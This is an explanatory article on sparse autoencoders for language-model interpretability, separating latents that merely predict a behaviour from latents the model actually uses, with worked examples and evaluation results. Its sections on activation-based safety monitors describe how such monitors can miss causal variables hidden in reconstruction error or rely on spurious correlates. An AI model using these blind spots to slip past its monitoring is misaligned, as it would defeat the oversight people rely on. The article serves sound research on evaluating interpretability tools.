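# Faithful and merely predictive features in learned dictionaries

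## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it is trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions. Adding a few of these directions together in the right amounts approximately reconstructs the larger network's activity at a given moment. Researchers hope that each direction represents a concept a person can name, such as Korean text or a medical diagnosis, and that the larger network uses that concept in its computation. The first can be true without the second, because a direction can activate reliably on a topic, and even predict what the model will do next, while nothing later in the model depends on it.

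### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, and that vector is the activation. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) reads from and adds to. In symbols, layer ℓ does this:

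h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the residual stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added to it. Information from an early layer can therefore persist to the end of the network whether or not a later layer uses it.

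Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly because a neuron, a single entry in an MLP's hidden layer, can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

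A year earlier, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) had proposed a possible explanation. It assumes that the model represents its variables, or features, as directions in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the use of those extra directions to store more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, they are rarely active together, so interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and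 dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored additional ones, with some interference.

The design of SAEs is based on superposition, which Barez and colleagues still class as a hypothesis in large language models. If it holds, individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, and there are more directions to find than there are neurons.

### The dictionary and its loss

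Write x for an activation with n entries. An SAE with m latents, where m is much larger than n, computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function f that sets most of the results to zero. The output z is a list of m non-negative values, one per latent. A latent fires on a token when its value is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each value by that latent's column of W_dec, called the decoder direction, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂.

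*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the thing in the model that the unit may or may not capture. Many other papers use "feature" for both, which assumes that the unit captures something in the model when that is the question at issue.

Training adjusts the weights over a very large set of activations (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues) to make this loss small:

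L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and λ sets how heavily that use is penalized. Each term has a corresponding summary number. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, and L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Designers usually hold every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving all the latent values and doubling the lengths of all the decoder directions, without making the SAE any sparser.

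An example with two dimensions and three latents shows the trade-off. Let x = (1, 2) and b_dec = 0, with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder's rows equal those directions, so that before biases it computes 1, 2 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Let f be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let S(z) be the sum of the values in z. We can now compare two choices of encoder bias.

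| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| b_enc | (−3, −3, 0) | (0, 0, −3) |
| z | (0, 0, 2.2) | (1, 2, 0) |
| x̂ | (1.32, 1.76) | (1, 2) |
| Squared error | 0.16 | 0 |
| Active latents | 1 | 2 |
| Loss at λ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Loss at λ = 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.50 |

For the same activation, the exact reconstruction with two latents has the lower loss when the sparsity penalty has a small weight, and the rougher reconstruction with one latent has the lower loss when the weight is large.

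### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Bricken and colleagues used the sum in the example, known as an L1 penalty, because gradient descent can't minimize a direct count of active latents, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. An L1 penalty also falls whenever an active value shrinks, so it makes the readings too low. For encoder A at λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when latent 3 reads 1.95 instead of 2.2.

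TopK keeps the k largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, but it gives a simple token as many latents as a complicated one. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied TopK to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed that rule by ranking values across a whole batch of n tokens and keeping the top n × k, so one token may get a single latent and another more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch.

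*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces the JumpReLU sparse autoencoder, which learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. The loss directly penalises the number of active latents. Because this count has no useful gradient, training uses an estimated one.

The papers of 2023 and 2024 established the method using dictionaries that were either closed or tiny by current standards. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Researchers can now download dictionaries for whole families of open models. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its JumpReLU dictionaries have up to a million latents and L0 targets between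 10 and 150. It also includes transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides TopK dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with k at 50 or 100. In Qwen3-8B, 50 or 100 active latents, out of some 65,000, represent a vector of 4,096 numbers.

### The two halves of a latent

A latent's encoder row, together with its bias and any threshold, sets when the latent fires and how strongly. Its decoder direction sets what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The encoder row and decoder direction are separate parameters and need not match. Encoders A and B above share every decoder direction but decompose the same activation in incompatible ways. McDougall and colleagues start each encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction, then let the two diverge during training. In separate experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse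 Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest of the SAE.

A latent's encoder and decoder directions can usefully differ, because when directions overlap, the one that best reconstructs a feature is often poor at detecting it. For example, the activation (1, 2) has a dot product of 2.2 with d₃ even when encoder B leaves latent 3 inactive, so a good encoder has to discount such interference. But letting the two directions differ also allows training to settle on an encoder that fails to activate the latent in some cases where the feature is present, or on a decoder direction that combines several things that tend to occur together.

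A good result from testing a latent's encoder is weak evidence about its decoder, and vice versa. Reading the texts on which a latent fires tests the encoder. Steering tests the decoder, because it adds the decoder direction to an activation and measures how the output changes.

### How latents get their names

Training produces numbered latents without labels. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent activates most strongly and look for what they share. With tens of thousands of latents per layer, nobody labels a whole dictionary by hand. In the pipeline the Qwen Team describes, a stronger language model reads the passages and writes a short description of the common pattern.

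McDougall and colleagues also score the descriptions. A model sees sequences on which the latent fires and others on which it does not, and writes a description. It then gets that description with a shuffled list of sequences and must pick out those that make the latent fire. A high score means the description predicts firing on similar text.

Scores like this can be too high for descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Under an earlier scoring method, an explanation covering every instance of "stop" scored well, because the method gave much more weight to covering the cases where the unit fired than to avoiding false matches. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where latents are more specific.

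All these names describe the encoder half. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also covers methods that start from the decoder and list the output words whose vectors line up best with a latent's direction. In the survey's example, the latent fires on a passage about cooking starch and its top words include "food", "Foods" and "product", so the two approaches agree. Training does not guarantee this agreement, and a label based only on the texts where a latent fires does not indicate whether the two approaches agree.

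### What the loss leaves out

The loss depends only on x, quantities the SAE computes from x, and constants. TopK and BatchTopK recipes add a small term to revive latents that have stopped firing, which also depends only on reconstruction error. No term measures what the model's later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues noted this about their own method and saw it as an advantage, since a latent's downstream effects, which training ignores, can serve as an independent check.

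In the toy example, which encoder describes the model correctly depends on how the next layer uses x, but the figures in the table do not. If the next layer uses the two coordinates of x separately, one for verb tense and the other for language, then encoder B describes the model correctly and encoder A does not, yet the loss is lower for A at λ = 0.5. If the next layer instead responds only to position along d₃, then A describes the model correctly, yet the loss is lower for B at λ = 0.1.

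A real SAE trains on billions of activations, and the case for optimism rests on that scale. Barez and colleagues argue that if activations are sparse sums of features, decades of work on dictionary learning give fair confidence that the method can recover those features. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because they feared that more powerful algorithms might extract information that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good at extraction as the model is. This is a sensible argument about what later layers could read, but it doesn't establish what they actually read. Regularities in the training text can shape a dictionary as easily as regularities in the model's computation can.

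As a partial exception, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries with an added loss term for the change in the model's output probabilities when x̂ replaces x. This makes training depend on the model's later computation. But the term still measures the effect of the reconstruction as a whole, and a latent can help lower the loss without playing the role its name suggests.

### Probes and monitors

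A linear probe is a simpler way to get a readable number out of an activation. Someone collects activations, labels each one (toxic or harmless, say) and fits a weight vector w and a bias b so that

p = σ(w · x + b)

approximates the probability of the label, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe needs labelled examples and answers one question. An SAE needs no labels and yields thousands of latents, any of which may or may not match the question someone has in mind. Gao and colleagues used probes to look for matches: for each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they fitted a probe with a single input to every latent in turn and kept the best. A good fit shows that some latent tracks the concept. Barez and colleagues place probes among the methods that reveal encoded information, and do not count them as mechanistic unless someone also intervenes on the model.

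A safety monitor on activations is a program that runs alongside a model in use. It reads the activation at a chosen layer, computes a score from a probe or from the values of a few latents, and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor might log the conversation, alert a human reviewer or stop the reply. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring for a specific feature as one use of a good dictionary. The Qwen Team has since built a classifier that sorts toxic text from other text by applying a simple rule to selected latents, and tested whether latents chosen on English examples also work in other languages. The classifier works if those latents fire on toxic text and not on other text, which they could do even if the model's later layers didn't use them.

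## The difference between predicting a behaviour and causing it

Someone who says that a model has a latent for toxicity may mean any of four things.

- Reconstruction: the latent helps rebuild the activation.
- Prediction: the latent's firing goes along with toxic text, or with something the model does in response to it.
- Presence: the activation contains information about toxicity.
- Use: the model's later layers draw on that information, in the role that the latent's label states.

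If a latent predicts a behaviour, the activation must contain information about that behaviour, because the encoder computes the latent's value from the activation alone. The converse doesn't hold, because an activation can contain information that no latent tracks. The model also doesn't necessarily use information just because the activation contains it, a latent predicts the behaviour from it, or the dictionary reconstructs it.

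Philosophers also distinguish between a system containing information and using it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises Harding's 2023 criteria for when activations represent a property: they must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the verdicts less general. This loss of generality is hard to avoid for latents, since a model can use the same latent for one task and not for another.

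### A case with two variables

Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the later layers only compute y = 3a. Entry a is 1 on 10% of inputs, and b matches a 98% of the time, whether a is 0 or 1. A latent fires when b is 1, and we use it to predict when y will be 3.

Of 10,000 inputs, a is 1 on 1,000, and the latent fires on 980 of those. It also fires on 180 of the other 9,000. Its recall, the share of real cases on which it fires, is 0.98. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 980/1,160, or about 0.84. Setting b to zero everywhere doesn't change the output on any input, because b does not appear in the formula for y. This latent meets the criteria for reconstruction, prediction and presence, but not the one for use.

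The latent works as a detector only while b stays correlated with a. If b becomes independent of a and still equals 1 on 10% of inputs, the latent fires on 100 of the 1,000 real cases and on 900 of the others. Precision and recall both fall to 0.10, even though the model's computation has not changed.

SAE training does not favour the causal variable a over the merely predictive b. The variance of b is about 0.103 and that of a is 0.09, so leaving out b gives a slightly larger reconstruction error than leaving out a. A dictionary could also use a single latent for both entries, with decoder direction (1, 1). Whether that latent fires on a or on b, the reconstruction is wrong by the same amount on the 2% of inputs where a and b differ. Ablating the version that fires on b would even change y, because its decoder direction includes a. The ablation would correctly show that the decoder direction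 affects y, but it would not show that the encoder follows b instead of a.

An analyst could work out from data alone that b has no effect on y, by looking at the inputs where a and b differ. If they never differed, y = 3a and y = 3b would fit every natural input equally well, and only editing the activation or looking at the weights could show which was right. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Natural prompts show how the output responds only along the directions in which activations naturally vary. If an edit leaves those directions, no correlation, however strong, determines the size or even the sign of its effect.

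The gap is large. Guo and colleagues tested SAEs on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Among single-latent ablations that changed the output, a linear probe predicted the direction of the change in 17–35% of cases. A prediction from the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation, was right in 91–97%. The probe scores below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong, and partly because it reads only the last token, where many of the latents never fire. In an example the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent ranked first on observational evidence barely changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

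### The same problem in probing research

Researchers who trained probes on language models ran into this problem before SAEs were in use. They first worried about whether the information was present in the activations, because a flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, and its accuracy may then reveal little about them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's label. On the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so its success on parts of speech is better evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for controls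 but criticised this one because it hardly resembles language, since a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb.

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether a network uses the information the probe recovers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, both figures fell to between 63% and 64%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

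A general language model is a harder case, because almost any property of a sentence might help to predict a word. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT by deleting information from its final activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

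| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech and phrase boundaries are about equally easy to read from BERT, but only removing part of speech does damage. Much of that damage comes from deleting so many directions of any kind, as the comparison with random directions shows. Removing phrase boundaries did have a small effect when the target word was hidden from BERT: removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

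### Latent 17,491

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), a small study of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), shows how convincing a predictive latent can look. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the model 300 prompts like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is Anna. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. They encoded its layer 8 activations with a public SAE of 24,576 latents and looked for latents that fired differently on failures and successes.

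Latent 17,491 ranked first, with an average value of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. It fired on 42 of the 61 failures but only 3 of the 239 successes. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys. The object being handed over was "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of these, compared with 19 of the other 255. One possible explanation is that the word "keys" activates a concept from encryption, which then disrupts the choice of name.

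Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the latent caused the failures by subtracting its contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. If the latent was the cause, accuracy should have risen. Instead, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

They then checked whether the SAE was needed to predict failure. A simple classifier on the raw activations ranked a random failure above a random success 92.9% of the time. The figure was 92.7% for the best hundred latents together and 83.9% for latent 17,491 alone.

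Finally, they generated prompts from five random seeds, keeping the model and the SAE the same. GPT-2 small failed on 75–93% of the "keys" prompts for every seed, but latent 17,491 ranked first for only one. The latents that replaced it were all in the original top ten, with effect sizes of 2.78 to 2.90, compared with 2.93 for latent 17,491. So the dictionary probably contains a group of latents that mark these prompts about equally well, and the choice of prompts determines which ranks first.

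The ablation may have failed because the latent is a by-product of processing the word "keys", because the cause is spread over several latents, or because the damage happens before layer 8. The near-ties make the second explanation hard to dismiss, since removing one latent left the rest of the group in place. The result is evidence against latent 17,491 causing these failures on its own at layer 8, but the model might still use it to predict other words.

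### What "faithful" means

Research on circuits, small parts of a model thought to carry out a task, usually applies the word "faithful" to outputs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness as how closely its behaviour matches the full model's, averaged over the task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness and contrasts it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. In the example above, the formula y = 3b gives the right output on 98% of inputs, so it scores well on behavioural faithfulness, but it gets the mechanism wrong.

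When applied to a single latent, "faithful" needs a narrower sense than matching the model's whole mechanism. A latent is faithful if it fires when its feature is present and represents something that the model's later computation uses in the stated role. It is merely predictive if we know only that its firing correlates with a concept or behaviour. The broader standard becomes important for transcoders, which replace part of the model's computation.

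The role has to be stated because the verdict depends on it. Barez and colleagues ask whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific for a target behaviour, and the answers can change when the target does. The role can also be hard to identify. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a latent may support the same function across contexts without consistently encoding any particular information.

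Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) argues that the right measure depends on the situation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studied explanations that pick out the important words in an input. One measure is whether the prediction stays the same when only those words are kept, and another is whether it changes when they are deleted. Both are reasonable, but they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either is enough for a negative verdict, then "awful" passes the first measure but fails the second, because "dreadful" remains after "awful" is deleted.

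### Backups, by-products and rare inputs

The same thing happens inside a model when a cause has a backup. In a modified version of the two-variable example, y is 3 whenever either a or b is 1. The table gives the share of inputs on which the output changes when we set a variable to zero.

| Set to zero | Output reads only a | Output reads a or b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | 0.2% |
| b | 0% | 1.8% |
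| Both | 10% | 11.8% |

In the second model, ablating one variable at a time makes both look almost irrelevant, though together they determine the output completely. Latents for a and b would both be faithful here. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends ablating combinations of components, and also switching a component on where it is normally off. Setting b to 1 when both are 0 changes y in the second model and not in the first. It is less clear how often this matters. Mueller notes that language models have backup components that take over when others fail, but that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in large models. Causes usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Split latents are a more ordinary reason for concern. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, uses steering instead of ablation partly because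 removing one latent can leave others carrying the same concept.

A latent downstream of the original cause is faithful if the cause affects the output through the variable that the latent represents. Suppose an earlier variable sets both a and b. If the output depends only on a, a latent for b is merely predictive. If the earlier variable affects the output through b, a latent for b is faithful, even though b is not the original cause.

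Measuring effects only on the final output can hide intermediate steps. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, researchers had found a latent that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller measured effects on that latent instead of on the output, and found a chain leading up to it, from latents for particular numbers to latents for increasing sequences. Later computation uses these latents, so a description such as "helps detect an increasing sequence" can be correct even for a latent with little measurable effect on the next word.

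Most tests report averages, which can hide effects on rare inputs. Suppose the output depends on a as before, except on one input in 10,000, chosen independently of a and b, where it depends on b instead. On 1,000 random inputs, ablating b has about a 99% chance of changing nothing. A latent for b would then appear to have no effect, even if the exceptional inputs mattered most. A null result therefore applies only to the kinds of input tested. Testing on more inputs where the latent fires helps, but here b is 1 on more than a tenth of all inputs and almost never affects the output. To find its role, researchers would have to guess what the exceptional inputs have in common and test those.

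## What reconstruction scores measure and what they miss

Papers that introduce a new SAE design usually report how closely it reconstructs activations at a given level of sparsity. Some scores compare the reconstruction x̂ with the activation x. Others replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how the output changes. Both kinds take little compute, need no labels, and evaluate the dictionary as a whole.

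### The formulas

Write E for an average over tokens. Apart from L0, two scores need only the activations and the SAE:

Mean squared error = E‖x − x̂‖²

Explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Mean squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so its values aren't comparable across layers or models. Explained variance corrects for this. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

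The other scores need the model. Researchers run it up to the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, and let the remaining layers finish. The usual yardstick is next-token loss, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next. Let H_orig be the loss of the untouched model, H* the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and H_0 the loss with the activation set to zero. Then:

Rise in loss = H* − H_orig

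Loss recovered = (H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the second formula with this zero baseline. The baseline inflates the score because setting a whole activation to zero makes the model's predictions much worse. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the spliced loss is 3.3 and the zeroed loss is 12. Loss recovered is then 8.7/9, or about 0.97. If replacing the activation with its average gave a loss of 6, the same SAE would score 0.90 against that baseline. In both cases the spliced model assigns the right token a probability about 26% lower (in the geometric mean) than the original model does.

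Next-token loss looks only at the token that came next, so changes can cancel. Suppose two continuations are equally common, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If splicing swaps these to 0.4 and 0.6, the average loss stays exactly the same. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution p of the original model with the distribution q of the spliced one:

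KL divergence = E[ Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. For the swapped probabilities it gives 0.08 instead of zero.

### Variance that nothing reads

Explained variance weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, which may be unrelated to how much the model uses it. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries, u with variance 99 and v with variance 1, and the later layers use only v. A dictionary that reproduces u exactly and always returns the average for v has an explained variance of 0.99 but loses everything the model uses. One that does the reverse scores 0.01 but leaves the model's output unchanged.

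Splicing exposes the problem because the first dictionary raises the loss and the second doesn't. But spliced scores are averages, so they can hide failures on rare inputs, just as average ablation effects can. A reconstruction that adds 10 to the loss on one token in 10,000 raises the average by only 0.001.

### Good scores from the wrong dictionary

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so all of them could have matched the true features.

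When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK decoder direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features a long-tailed range of frequencies, which is closer to real activations. The most common feature appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. Worryingly, all four designs now reached the same 71% explained variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Under this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all firings, so most features contribute little to the error.

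A wrong dictionary can reconstruct x well because it contains so many directions. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some set of 20 will usually add up to something near x, whether or not those 20 helped produce x. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize a similar explanation for their results on real models. Their synthetic features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, but the four designs behaved similarly on a separate benchmark with correlated features. There, a TopK dictionary with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK dictionary with 100 both explained about 89–90% of the variance, while the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

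### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could not fully learn. One had a frozen random decoder and another a frozen random encoder. A third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the headline results, the best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing.

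The interpretability score measures how well a latent's description predicts when the latent fires. Sparse probing classifies text using the best single latent. Causal editing swaps latent values to change one fact in the model's output while leaving related facts intact.

The headline figures come from different restricted versions, so the full results are more informative. The full results are for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

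| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The version with a frozen decoder comes close on probing and interpretability, but both test only the encoder, which was still trained. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5.

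The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction. But a unit-length direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a remaining component of length 0.6, which training can point at a feature. The resulting similarity of about 0.6 is far above the 0.02 or so typical of unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions. The soft-frozen SAE's success at causal editing is therefore weak evidence that random directions are enough. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner test, and it scored 0.55.

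The causal editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and probing results at chance, but it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

The experiment shows that a respectable score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Probing with a single latent is especially easy to pass, because among tens of thousands of latents some will match almost any concept by chance. Trained latents still have some advantage over random ones. In the 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues ran, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The scores are also averages, or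 the best of many, so there may be much stronger evidence for a particular latent. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should also train the restricted versions and report the gaps in scores.

### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another way to test the scores is to randomise the language model rather than the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and on the models before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place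 of each token's vector.

In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was often similar too. But in the smallest models the trained version scored noticeably higher, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer transformer.

Random weights still pass on information about the input. If x is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a sparse sum of new directions, so the sparse structure of language can remain in the activations of an untrained network. An SAE can then find a latent for a particular word, and a description such as "fires on the word *river*" will predict its firing very well.

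Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's firing was spread over different tokens. In random models, latents tended to respond to one token or a handful. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. So the SAEs of trained models did contain something extra, but the standard scores didn't reflect it. Loss recovered doesn't give a useful comparison either, because a random model predicts text so badly that there is almost no performance to recover.

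### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's error, ε = x − x̂, is the part of the activation x that it fails to reconstruct. Much of this error is systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that one linear function of the activation predicts a large fraction of the error vector, and another accurately predicts the error's size. A small SAE's errors also predict how large a bigger SAE's errors will be on each token, so the bigger SAE tends to reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

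Predictable error can have benign causes. If a sparsity penalty made every reading 10% too low, and biases played no part, ε would be exactly 0.1x. A feature with no latent would also make part of ε linearly predictable, since its whole contribution ends up there, and a bigger dictionary might capture it. The nonlinear remainder is harder to explain. *Decomposing The Dark Matter* found that it is harder for a second SAE to learn, which suggests that it contains a smaller proportion of features that don't yet have a latent. It still raises the model's loss in proportion to its size.

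Researchers who trace a model's computation through SAE latents usually include the error ε as an extra, unlabeled node, because without it their graph would not reproduce the model's output. A monitor that reads only latents leaves this error out. In the example with u and v, the variable that determines the output is entirely in the error, so the monitor would miss it even if every latent worked perfectly.

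### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a standard set of eight measures, in response to such doubts. One measure is loss recovered at a given sparsity. The others are interpretability, sparse probing, causal editing, absorption (whether a latent fails to fire on cases of its own concept), unlearning of a chosen subject, and two tests that ablate latents and measure the effect on classifiers trained on activations. Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents each.

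The usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is a limited measure of an SAE's quality. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction but explain nothing.

The results support the concern in less extreme cases. At L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, and Matryoshka came fifth of seven. But in the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, sparse probing and causal editing. Larger dictionaries reconstructed better and had more interpretable latents, but in most designs they were worse at keeping each concept in its own small group of latents. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would therefore often mean picking the wrong one for these other tasks.

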